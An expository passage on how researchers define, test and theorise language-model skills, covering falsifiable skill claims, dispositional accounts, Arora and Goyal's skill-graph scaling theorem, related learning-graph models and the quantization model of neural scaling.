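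Suppose the model gets 34 of the new syllogisms right. A model with a success rate of 0.9 would score 34 or lower about one time in five, so this score should not surprise the researcher. The 0.9 is also only an estimate from 40 questions, and the real rate could easily be 0.85. Memorised answers about whales would not help with sprells, and nobody can say whether all sprells are mips, so both of the other explanations become much less plausible.

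If the model gets only 20 right, the researcher has to give up the claim. A success rate of 0.9 would produce a score this low less than once in a billion tests, while guessing would produce about 20 on average. The deductive-skill explanation would be wrong but not circular, because the researcher had committed to a prediction that could fail.

After a score of 20, the researcher might say that the model has a deductive skill, but only for familiar words. This would add a skill just to explain a failure, unless the researcher also said how to test for it. One test could use new arguments in familiar words that are valid but have false conclusions, such as "All birds can talk. All penguins are birds. So all penguins can talk." A model that can deduce with familiar words should accept this argument, but one that only judges whether conclusions are true should reject it.

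Even a model that scored 34 might be using a shortcut, such as accepting any conclusion that begins with "all" when both premises begin with "all". This rule gives the right answer for the whales and the sprells, but the wrong answer for "All sprells are mips. All dorfs are mips. So all sprells are dorfs." If the test had few arguments like this one, a model using the rule could still score well after the words were changed. The next test would therefore need many of them, much like the examples that revealed BERT's shortcuts.

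### What a disposition adds

Defenders of skill explanations can reply that a skill is a disposition, like the solubility of salt. In the usual analysis, which Cummins gives, to call salt water-soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, other things being equal. This is true even of salt that nobody has ever put in water. Tønnessen similarly describes a skill as a potentiality that is more stable than any particular performance. People keep their language skills while asleep, and a reader who can't concentrate may read badly without having become a worse reader.

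Understood this way, "deductive skill 0.9" is a claim about more than the 36 right answers, because it also covers syllogisms that the model has not seen. The critic is therefore wrong to conclude that the explanation adds nothing. The added claim may still be false, and the second test is meant to check whether it is.

Explaining something by a disposition also excludes some other explanations. Molière's candidate implied at least that people fall asleep because of the opium and not because they were tired or expected it to work, which would be false of a sugar pill. Similarly, someone who explains a score by a skill implies that the model was not just lucky and had not seen the answers. Harding and Sharadin mention a case where this would have been a mistake. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset for testing whether a system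 can tell causes from effects. A good score on it would therefore be poor evidence of skill in causal reasoning. Using the word "skill" does not show that no answers were leaked, so the researcher has to check.

Another reply is that scientists often define a theoretical term through its relations to other terms. In Newton's mechanics, mass relates force to acceleration and also determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, so someone can weigh a ball and predict how hard it will be to throw. Researchers could define deductive skill through several relations too, for example that models with more of it write better proofs and notice more contradictions. No single score would then define the skill ("What would make a skill measure valid" discusses definitions of this kind).

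Cummins agrees that capacities such as learning a language or seeing depth are dispositions. But he holds that they are the main things psychologists must explain, and that successful prediction does not explain them. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not make the tables more accurate. By this standard, a score of 34 on the second test would show that the researcher's generalisation was good, but the model's success would still need explaining.

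Cummins has in mind functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and describing how they work together. A person can multiply 27 by 32 because they can multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and carry out other small steps in the right order. The analysis explains more when the steps are much simpler than the whole capacity and different in kind from it. It must also end in capacities that the system's structure can account for, because otherwise there is no reason to think the system works this way. For syllogisms, the analysis might be that the model identifies the three groups in an argument, works out how they could overlap, and looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

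Side effects can help show which analysis is right. Cummins compares two machines that multiply correctly, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. The second machine takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, but the first does not. The answers alone would not distinguish the machines, but the timing does. Similarly, if a language model that writes out its reasoning solves syllogisms by searching through possible cases, it should use more tokens on syllogisms with more cases to check. This would be independent evidence, because the skill was meant to explain the number of right answers, not the number of tokens.

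Cummins's standard is probably too strict for some everyday questions. If one model scores 36 and another scores 20, a researcher might explain the gap by saying that the better model can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This explanation is thin and doesn't show how the model does it, but it rules out leaked answers as the cause of the gap, and the researcher can test it.

### Succeeding if it tried

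Harding and Sharadin develop the dispositional reply into a definition for language models. They start from the view that a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities. They think most machine learning researchers hold this view without stating it. One advantage of the view is that it requires reliable success, so a program that picks words at random does not get credit for an occasional right answer. Another is that it allows for a model that has an ability but fails to show it because of a bad prompt, just as a vase expert may fail to spot a forgery in poor light.

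But this view also counts coincidental success. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases and their labels. Or he may be sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the ones in bad condition. Neither would show that he can detect forgeries.

They therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, a model can do a task if, in at least some conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

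"Trying" is their shorthand for the part about the best explanation, and it does not require the model to have a will or intentions. They propose testing whether a model is trying by changing the input. If it is, the output should change when the researcher alters something that matters to the task, but not when the alteration is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly outputs 57. But if the researcher changes 23 to 24, the model will presumably still output 57, so it was not trying to add. Or suppose the prompt includes the same sum but asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to output 57. If the researcher replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", the output will probably change although the sum is the same, so this model was not trying to add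 either. A model can also pass the test for trying and still get every sum wrong, for example if its answers are always one too high.

To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculate the fraction of the rest that are correct. If the model reliably succeeds under any one of these sets, it has the capability.

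This helps separate what a model cannot do from what it can do but doesn't. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, to stop a model from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the ability intact and makes the model less likely to try, which would explain why unusual prompts can bring the behaviour back. They similarly argue that examples in a prompt can get the model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already trying.

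Altering a premise of a syllogism so that the conclusion no longer follows should change the model's answer from yes to no. Replacing the whales with sprells does not affect the logic, so the answer should stay the same. The invented words can therefore also help show whether the 36 right answers were attempts at deduction.

Discarding outputs is risky, though. Suppose a model gets 20 of the 40 invented-word syllogisms right, but only 10 of its answers pass the test for trying, and 9 of those are correct. Its success rate when it tries is 0.9, even though it did no better than guessing overall. A researcher who was free to decide which failures were real attempts could protect almost any skill claim this way. Harding and Sharadin reduce the risk by requiring researchers to choose the test for trying in advance, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.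 It would also help if researchers always reported how many outputs they discarded.

The definition is not circular even though the behavioural test for trying consists of more results. The answers to altered questions are different data from the 36 right answers, and they could have turned out otherwise. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that results may still not settle the matter. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so the researcher has nothing irrelevant to change. It is also unclear how much a researcher has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful. And no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of real understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together.

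To determine what a model is trying to do, researchers may have to look inside it and intervene on its representations. Many philosophers think an action has an aim only because of some inner state of whoever performs it. If they are right, what a model is trying to do ultimately depends on its internal computation.

Another difficulty is that a model might be unable to try. Suppose training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment from the philosophy of human abilities: a model would have the ability only if it could succeed by trying something practically available to it. For a model that only writes text, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action.

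### Questions to ask of a skill definition

A reader of a skill explanation can ask how the skill is defined, what could show that the model lacks it, and what it predicts beyond the data used to identify it. The answers for "deductive skill 0.9" depend on which of two things the researcher means by it.

| | A name for the score | A claim about arguments in any words |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the skill? | The model's answers to 40 syllogisms | The logical definition of a valid argument, and a stated range of arguments |
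| What could show that the model lacks it? | Nothing, once the score is known | About 20 right out of 40 with invented words, or failure on arguments that catch a shortcut |
| What does it predict beyond its own data? | Nothing | About 36 right out of 40 on new syllogisms |

Both cases use the same wording, so readers often have to check how the researcher tested the skill to tell which is meant. A skill that researchers derive from statistics may predict results on new tasks although nobody can say what it is, while a skill from a list that experts drew up beforehand may be clearly defined but predict very little.

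## Skills as groups of texts

In Arora and Goyal's theory, a skill is something readers need in order to understand certain texts, but the theory does not say what any skill consists of. Arora and Goyal use only the scaling laws and the links between skills and texts to derive guarantees that improve as a model's loss falls, for most skills and most combinations of skills. The proof is mathematically sound, but it is less clear what the word "skill" adds to it.

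### The skill graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines. Here, some points stand for skills and others for texts of one paragraph to a few pages. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. Winograd's sentence about the councilmen would have lines to pronoun resolution, to understanding the word "because", and to knowledge about permits and demonstrators. Scholars have named thousands of skills, and Arora and Goyal think that trained models have learned many more that nobody has named. Their theory assumes that such a graph exists, but it doesn't require anyone to list the skills or draw the graph.

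Each text is assumed to require exactly $k$ skills, drawn at random and independently of each other. The lecture slides *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024) call this the mixing assumption. The reasoning is that texts with a difficult pronoun can be about almost anything, so the other skills they require vary widely.

An unspecified process adds multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", to a text to test whether a model understands it. The model has to predict only the answer, not the question. Its competence at a skill is its success rate on the texts linked to that skill, or more precisely, one minus its average error on those texts' questions. Competence at a pair of skills is defined the same way, using the texts that require both.

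### Counting one failure against every skill

A wrong answer on a text that requires five skills doesn't reveal which skill the model lacked. Arora and Goyal count the failure equally against all five, even if the model was perfect at four and weak only at the fifth. They also count it against each of the ten pairs of these skills, each of the ten triples, and so on.

The paper describes this accounting as conservative because it gives a lower bound on the model's "true" competence at each skill. According to the paper, its great advantage is that it doesn't require defining what skills are or what it means to combine them. But "true competence" is then also undefined, because success on the linked texts is the theory's only measure.

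This way of counting can also give the model too much credit. A right answer counts in favour of all five skills, even if the model guessed or used a shortcut, and a guess between two options is right half the time. The lower bound holds only if the model can't succeed without all five skills, which the theory assumes when it links the question to those skills.

### From the loss to failed texts

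Scaling laws predict a model's loss on ordinary next words, but not on added questions. Arora and Goyal connect the two by assuming that the model's average loss on the questions equals its excess entropy to within a small factor, such as 1.1.

Chen and Arora give an example that makes this plausible. A text begins "The glass fell off the table onto the marble floor and". Seven in eight people would continue with "shattered" and one in eight with "bounced", but a model reverses these probabilities. Its excess entropy at this point is about 2.1 bits. If the model's average excess entropy were 0.1 bits, it could make errors this large on at most about one word in twenty. A low loss therefore rules out frequent misunderstandings of this kind, but not those that a question would expose and that hardly affect the next words.

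The process that writes the questions may tailor them to the model being tested. In support of the assumption, Arora and Goyal prove that wherever a model's excess entropy is $\epsilon$, there is a question with two possible answers that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.02$, that is at most one time in five. The model must choose which of two lists contains the next word, and the lists depend on where the model's probabilities differ from people's. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that such questions are fairly artificial. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the errors, which a question that every model could answer would also satisfy, so it doesn't show that the questions would reveal what a model has misunderstood.

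Tailoring also makes models harder to compare. If two models answer different questions about the same texts, a model with a competence of 0.9 may not be better at the skill than one with 0.8. There is also evidence against a close link between loss and results in general. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites studies in which models' results on tasks levelled off while their loss kept improving.

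The last step converts the average loss into the share of failed texts, $\theta$. A text counts as failed if the model's total loss on its questions is at least one half. If the average loss per text is $\delta$, then $\theta$ is at most $2\delta$, since a larger share would push the average above $\delta$. For example, if the average loss is 0.05, at most 10 per cent of texts failed.

### How unevenly the failures can fall

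Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts. Every text has the same number of lines, so 10 per cent of all lines lead to failed texts, and the average failure rate over all skills is also about 10 per cent. But the rates for individual skills could differ widely. The model has learned from texts that require these skills, so its failures may depend on the skills in ways that nobody understands. Arora and Goyal therefore allow the failed texts to be any 10 per cent of the texts.

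If each text required only one skill, all the failures could fall on the texts for a chosen fifth of the skills, and the model would fail on half of those texts. With eight random skills per text, the failures can't be concentrated as much. Only about 1 per cent of texts require five or more of the chosen skills, so about nine in ten failures must fall on texts where at least half of the required skills are outside the chosen fifth. Even if the failures are placed to affect the chosen skills as much as possible, the average failure rate for those skills is only about 23 per cent.

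The main theorem turns this into a guarantee for all placements at once. Let $\alpha$ be the share of skills that may be exceptions, and let $\beta$ be a number greater than 1. Suppose that

$$H(\theta) < k\,\theta\, D(\beta\alpha \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where

$$H(x) = x\log_2\frac{1}{x} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$$

$$D(x \,\|\, \alpha) = x\log_2\frac{x}{\alpha} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}$$

Then, almost certainly, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the skills have a failure rate of at most $\beta\theta$, however the failures are placed. (Arora and Goyal write the condition in a longer but equivalent form.) $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula also used for excess entropy, applied here to two possible outcomes.

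The proof counts the ways the guarantee could fail. There are about $2^{H(\theta)N}$ ways to choose which of the $N$ texts fail. A group containing a share $\alpha$ of the skills should receive about the same share of the lines from the failed texts. To have a failure rate of $\beta\theta$, the group would have to receive a share $\beta\alpha$, which has a probability of about $2^{-k\theta N D(\beta\alpha \| \alpha)}$ for any one choice of failed texts. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected number of bad cases, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows if the condition holds. The proof must also account for the different groups of skills, but their number has little effect on the result if there are far fewer skills than texts.

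With $\theta = 0.1$, $H(\theta)$ is 0.469. If $k = 8$, then $k\theta = 0.8$, so the divergence has to exceed 0.586. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this happens once $\beta\alpha$ passes 0.613, which makes $\beta$ about 3.07 and $\beta\theta$ about 0.307. At least 80 per cent of skills therefore have at most about 31 per cent of their texts among the failures. The limit is lower when texts require more skills:

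| Skills per text | Limit on the failure rate for at least 80% of skills, when 10% of texts fail |
|---|---|
| Any number, by averaging alone | 50% |
| 2 | 50% (the theorem adds nothing) |
| 4 | 39.7% |
| 8 | 30.7% |
| 16 | 24.3% |

Arora and Goyal infer that, at the same loss, complex texts are better than simple ones at giving a model skills. A college textbook, for example, probably requires more skills per page than a primary school reader. They say the inference matches experts' intuition, but they know of no study that tested it. The calculation supports only the narrower claim that having more skills per text makes it harder for the failures to concentrate on some of the skills. The average failure rate is 10 per cent in every row of the table.

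The guarantee is weak for realistic losses. If the loss on the questions equalled the excess entropy of 0.13 that the Chinchilla formula gives for a very large model, up to 26 per cent of texts could fail. With eight skills per text, the theorem would then guarantee only that 80 per cent of skills have a failure rate below roughly 70 per cent. Actual competence could be much higher, so Chen and Arora call the result a minimum guaranteed competence.

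The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular skill. If there are 10,000 equally common skills and eight per text, each skill appears in fewer than one text in a thousand. A model could fail on all of those texts without noticeably raising its loss, so the theorem allows a model that is good at everything except resolving pronouns. In the general version of the theorem, some skills may be more common than others and the 80 per cent is weighted by frequency, so many rare skills could be exceptions.

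The mixing assumption is also too simple for a whole training corpus, since texts about finance require different skills from texts about chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for this by dividing the corpus into clusters, such as everyday writing, science and code, and assuming random mixing only within each cluster. But they can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster. A model could have a low overall loss and still do badly on a small cluster such as mathematics.

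### Pairs of skills and larger combinations

In the theory's best-known result, Arora and Goyal show that when a tenfold increase in size and training data halves a model's excess entropy, the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this guarantee to sets of four.

The proof joins texts two at a time and counts a joined text as failed if the model fails on either half. If the larger model fails on 5 per cent of single texts, it fails on at most 10 per cent of joined ones. With eight skills per text, each joined text requires 16 random skills, which can be grouped into eight random pairs. The calculation for pairs is the same as the earlier one for single skills, with 10 per cent failures and $k = 8$. For this model, at least 80 per cent of single skills have a failure rate of at most 16.5 per cent.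 For the same share of pairs and sets of four, the limits are 30.7 per cent and about 56 per cent respectively.

In the paper's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on $10^{10}$ tokens is good at single skills. The number of skills a model can combine doubles with each tenfold increase, so a larger model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens can combine eight. There are $(10^4)^8 = 10^{32}$ ways to choose eight skills in order, far more than any training text could contain. Even if the order doesn't matter, and even if each of the $10^{13}$ tokens began a new text with 16 skills, the model would see at most about one combination in 20 billion. It would still be competent at most combinations. Arora and Goyal call this slingshot generalization and regard it as evidence against the view that language models only repeat their training text.

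The theorem compares only guaranteed minimums, but later summaries often present it as a prediction about performance. In the short talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) says that a tenfold increase in scale gives a model competence on twice as many skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that the larger model has "the same level of competence" on combinations twice as large. However, the smaller model may have been far above its minimum on single skills, and the proof doesn't ensure that the larger model exceeds its minimum on pairs by as much.

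Pairs of skills, as the theory measures them, are also no harder on average than single skills. A failed text with eight skills counts against all eight of its skills and all 28 of its pairs. If a model fails on 10 per cent of texts, its average failure rate is therefore 10 per cent for single skills, pairs and triples, before any increase in scale. Chen and Arora mention the intuition that larger combinations are harder to learn, but the averages can't reflect it, because every text requires $k$ skills and no text tests a skill alone. The theorem gives worse guarantees for pairs only because failures could be distributed more unevenly among them.

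Generalization to new combinations therefore comes from the scaling law and the mixing assumption, not from the graph theory. Under the scaling law, the model will have a low loss on new texts. Under the mixing assumption, each new text requires a random set of skills, and nearly all of these sets are new to the model. A model that does well on the texts must then be able to handle new combinations, provided that the labels on the texts really are skills.

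### Labelling texts with lottery numbers

Arora and Goyal's proof also covers labels that are not skills, although they don't consider this case. Suppose someone gives each text eight numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10,000, regardless of what the text is about. The theorem requires only that each text has $k$ labels and that the labels are random, so it applies to these numbers as it does to skills.

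The model's competence at the number 4,217 is now its success rate on texts that happen to carry that number. If 10 per cent of all texts fail, at least 80 per cent of the numbers have a failure rate of at most 31 per cent. As the loss falls, the guarantees improve for single numbers and then for pairs. Nearly every new text carries eight numbers that never appeared together in training. The model succeeds on most of these texts without having learned the numbers or how to combine them.

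Random numbers fit the mixing assumption better than real skills do. A text that requires long division probably requires subtraction too, whereas the random numbers assigned to a text are independent by design. The theorem therefore can't show that the labels in a skill graph stand for skills, so that requires separate evidence.

This matters most if someone uses competence to explain results. Saying that a model does well on pronoun texts because it is competent at pronouns would be circular, since the theory defines this competence as success on those texts. Arora and Goyal avoid this circularity in their main argument. They start from the falling loss, which researchers measure without reference to skills, and derive a minimum success rate on most groups of texts. The explanation therefore comes from the loss, and the word "skill" is used only to describe how the texts are grouped.

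Two parts of the theory remain valuable. One is that the guarantee holds whichever texts the model fails on. The guarantee is hardly needed for numbers assigned to texts after training, since the model's failures can't depend on them and each number will have a failure rate close to the average. Real skills, however, affect the texts that a model learns from, so its failures could well concentrate on some skills. It isn't obvious that random mixing should limit this so strictly, or that one can calculate the limit knowing nothing about the model except its loss.

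The other is the claim about combinations, which researchers can test once they have chosen a list of real skills. They can ask a model to use metaphor and statistical reasoning in the same short text, but asking it to use the number 4,217 would be meaningless. Skill-Mix, a test that Arora developed with other colleagues, makes such requests with random sets of skills ("Skill lists fixed before the results" covers its results). Sébastien Bubeck, then a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that a model must be generalizing if it really performs such tasks by combining four of a thousand skills. The theorem doesn't establish that models do this, so researchers have to test for it. The results also depend on choices that the theory doesn't specify, such as which skills to list and how to judge whether a text uses them.

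### Adding a model of learning

Arora and Goyal deliberately avoid describing how training gives a model a skill. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, use the same kind of graph but add a rule for learning. Their simplest learner learns a skill from a text in which that skill is the only one it lacks, and then recognises the skill in every text.

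Suppose one text requires only division, another requires division and percentages, and a third requires percentages and irony. The learner acquires division from the first text, which leaves percentages as the only new skill in the second. Once the learner has acquired percentages, irony is the only new skill in the third. But if metaphor and sarcasm appear only in texts that require both, the learner never acquires either. Engineers use the same procedure to recover missing symbols in certain error-correcting codes. An equation with one missing symbol determines that symbol, which may leave another equation with only one missing.

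Let $c$ be the average number of skills per text and $R$ the number of training texts per skill. For large graphs, the share $p$ of new texts that the trained learner doesn't understand satisfies

$$p = 1 - \exp\left(-c\,e^{-cR(1-p)}\right)$$

To find the result of training, one substitutes $p = 1$ into the right-hand side, then keeps substituting the result back in until the value settles. With five skills per text, the learner fails on about 98 per cent of new texts if it had 2.4 training texts per skill, but on about one in 50,000 if it had 2.5. Below a threshold between these two ratios, learning soon stops, because each new skill makes too few other texts usable. Above it, each new skill makes enough of them usable for learning to continue.

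The threshold is about 1 training text per skill when texts require three skills on average, and about 1.5 when they require four. Complex texts therefore make learning harder in this theory, whereas Arora and Goyal conclude that they make it more effective. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal's comparison holds the loss fixed, but the difference shows how much a conclusion about complex texts depends on the theory's assumptions about learning. For example, a learner that can acquire two new skills at once needs only about 0.6 training texts per skill when texts require five skills.

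Liao and colleagues count a skill as learned only if the learner can tell whether any given text involves it. A group of texts can therefore be a skill only if learning from some of its members helps with the rest. Someone could group texts by attaching lottery numbers to them, but those groups would not be skills, because no learner could work out from one text what the number 4,217 means and then recognise it in others. A model's results no longer define its skills, because the learning rule and the training texts determine which skills it has, and its success on new texts follows from those skills.

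The learning rule is an optimistic assumption, however. With 10,000 skills and five per text, the learner would master nearly all the skills from about 25,000 texts, a tiny fraction of what language models are trained on. Liao and colleagues compare part of their mathematics with simulated random graphs, not trained language models. They also say that the skills of a real language are generally latent and hard to characterise.

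They extend the theory to specialised training, where a learner needs certain basic skills before it can acquire a specialised one. The learner must then pass both a threshold for basic texts and one for specialised texts. They also link learned skills that occur in the same text and ask when most of the skills form one connected network. With one skill per text on average, the learner's errors fall steadily as it gets more texts, but no such network forms until there are about 1.5 texts per skill.

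*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) puts a layer of "concepts" between texts and skills. The model learns concepts from texts by the same one-at-a-time procedure, and the number it can learn is proportional to its size. It acquires an advanced skill once it has at least one associated concept and all the simpler skills that skill requires.

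Nayak and Varshney can therefore prove, within their framework, that the best plan is to increase model size and data in equal proportion. Earlier skill-graph theories took this as given, and the developers of Chinchilla had found it by experiment. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. A small model runs out of room for concepts, while a very large one sees too few texts to learn them. However, in the plot that compares the theory with Chinchilla's numbers, Nayak and Varshney set the length of a text at 800,000 tokens, far more than the few pages that Arora and Goyal have in mind.

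Their account is also more specific about how skills combine. Two skills become linked if they occur together often enough in training, and the model can combine any skills that a chain of links connects. If it has seen irony with metaphor and metaphor with physics, it can combine irony with physics. In random graph theory, a large connected group appears once skills have more than one link each on average. With an average of two links, this group contains about 80 per cent of the skills, so the model's accuracy on a task that needs five random skills is at least 32 per cent. With three links, the minimum accuracy is 74 per cent. Small increases in training can therefore suddenly improve performance on complex tasks.

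Nayak and Varshney also explain why results sometimes level off and then rise again. A task may need both easy and very advanced skills, in which case accuracy stays flat after the model acquires the easy ones and rises again when it starts to acquire the advanced ones. This could well be true of some tasks. But nobody has measured how advanced the required skills are, and one could fit almost any series of plateaus and rises by choosing the skill levels after seeing the accuracy curve. The explanation would be much stronger if researchers assigned the levels beforehand.

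Ellis-Mohr and colleagues extend this framework from training to the reasoning a model does when answering a question. They describe reasoning as a partly random search through the model's learned skills, and derive formulas for the chance of success and the computation required. The formulas reproduce several observed patterns, such as accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of the computation. They also show how reasoning could improve results on a task where making the model larger no longer helps.

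All these theories would be easier to check if researchers could see the graph. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) trained models on an artificial language designed for the research, so its graph was known. This graph connects entities with properties instead of skills with texts. The theory predicts that the training needed before a sudden improvement grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. The results matched this prediction except at one step, which took about the same amount of training regardless of the number of properties. The models were probably learning the language's syntax at that step.

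*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks what models can do during pretraining, using simple tasks and tasks designed to combine them. The combined skills reliably emerged after their components. The paper presents this as empirical support for theories of this kind, and the order fits Nayak and Varshney's idea of prerequisites. It fits Arora and Goyal's theory less closely, because their measure gives single skills and combinations the same average competence at every stage. The order would also be unsurprising under almost any theory in which a combined task requires its parts.

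## Skills as units learned during training

The skill-graph theories do not specify what inside a language model corresponds to a skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns separate units of knowledge and skill one after another, and that each unit is a working part of the network. If so, researchers could identify a skill by when it appeared in training or where it is in the network, rather than by test results alone.

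### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues call the indivisible modules in a network "quanta", by analogy with Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in indivisible amounts. Each module retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. For example, a model that has to continue "2534 + 7261 =" needs some way of adding, because memorising the sums of all large numbers would be very inefficient.

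Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. To predict text well, a model must learn many separate quanta. It either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in the same order, starting with the most useful. Larger models and models with more training data get further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law. The hundredth quantum is rarer than the tenth by the same factor as the tenth is rarer than the first.

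The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. According to the hypothesis, the smooth curve is an average over a great many small jumps, which would reconcile the two observations.

### From separate steps to a smooth curve

Let $p_k$ be the share of predictions that use the $k$-th quantum:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

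Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction uses only one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of at least $a$ everywhere, plus an extra $b-a$ on predictions that need a later quantum:

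$$L_n = a + (b-a)\,(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + \dots)$$

When $n$ is large, an integral gives a good estimate of the sum in brackets, apart from the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$:

$$\int_n^\infty \frac{dx}{x^{\alpha+1}} = \frac{1}{\alpha n^{\alpha}}$$

Dividing by the constant and putting the result into the first formula gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha n^{\alpha}}$$

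The part of the loss above $a$ therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, having ten times as many quanta reduces this part to about 40 per cent of its original size.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with $N$ parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to $N$, so the loss above $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number $\tau$ of examples to learn a quantum. In a training set of $D$ examples, about $Dp_k$ use the $k$-th quantum, so the last quantum the model can learn is the $n$-th, where $Dp_n = \tau$. This makes $n$ proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above $a$ falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The exponent for training steps is the same if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

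Researchers had already observed a power law, so predicting one is a weak test of the theory. The link between the exponents is a better test. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent is 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, which is fairly close. Some rival theories predict that the two exponents are equal, which fits less well. But after comparing exponents from many studies, Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict their model.

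### Five hundred skills known in advance

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input is a string of 600 binary digits. Exactly one of the first 500 digits is a 1, and its position determines the subtask. For each subtask, the researchers randomly chose three fixed positions among the last 100 digits, and the network must predict whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

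In small networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, as the theory predicts.

The experiment is not circular, because the researchers knew which examples belonged to which skill before they trained any network. But they also built the separate skills and the power law into the experiment, so it shows that learning one skill after another can produce a scaling law, but not that this happens with language.

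Even on this dataset, one prediction was wrong. A subtask that was ten times rarer should have taken ten times as many training steps, but it took only about 6.5 times as many. As a result, the exponent for steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for steps.

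### Tokens that improve once and tokens that improve gradually

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens. For the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, falling by about 17 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest model did not fit the curve, and they left it out of the estimate.

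The theory for steps was inaccurate here too. From 0.083 it predicts an exponent of 0.077, this time higher than the measured values, which were between 0.037 and 0.06.

The losses on individual tokens also differed from those in the artificial task, where a network has either solved a subtask or not. The losses of language models did not divide into two such groups. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but more typically it fell at several sizes.

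Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics to describe how many quanta a token's loss depends on. A token is "monogenic" if its loss depends on a single quantum, like a disease caused by one gene, and "polygenic" if it depends on several. They interpret a sudden drop in loss as a sign of one quantum and gradual improvement as a sign of many.

It is hard to think of a curve that could count against this interpretation. One drop means one quantum, three drops mean three, and a smooth decline means many quanta with small effects. Adding up enough small steps can approximate any falling curve as closely as one likes. A researcher who counts the quanta from the curve and then uses them to explain the curve is adding skills after the fact ("When a skill explanation is circular"). A loss that rises with model size would be harder to explain, since learning more quanta is supposed to lower the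 loss. But a defender could still posit a quantum that helps on most texts and misleads the model on this one.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem. They say that the classification assumes the first two parts of their hypothesis. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and say that what models learn may not be discrete at all. They think a smooth process could be a simpler explanation than most tokens depending on many separate quanta. They also warn that some sudden drops may be noise, because they had only one training run for each model size. To check this, researchers could train several models of each size from different random starting points and see whether the average over the runs also drops suddenly.

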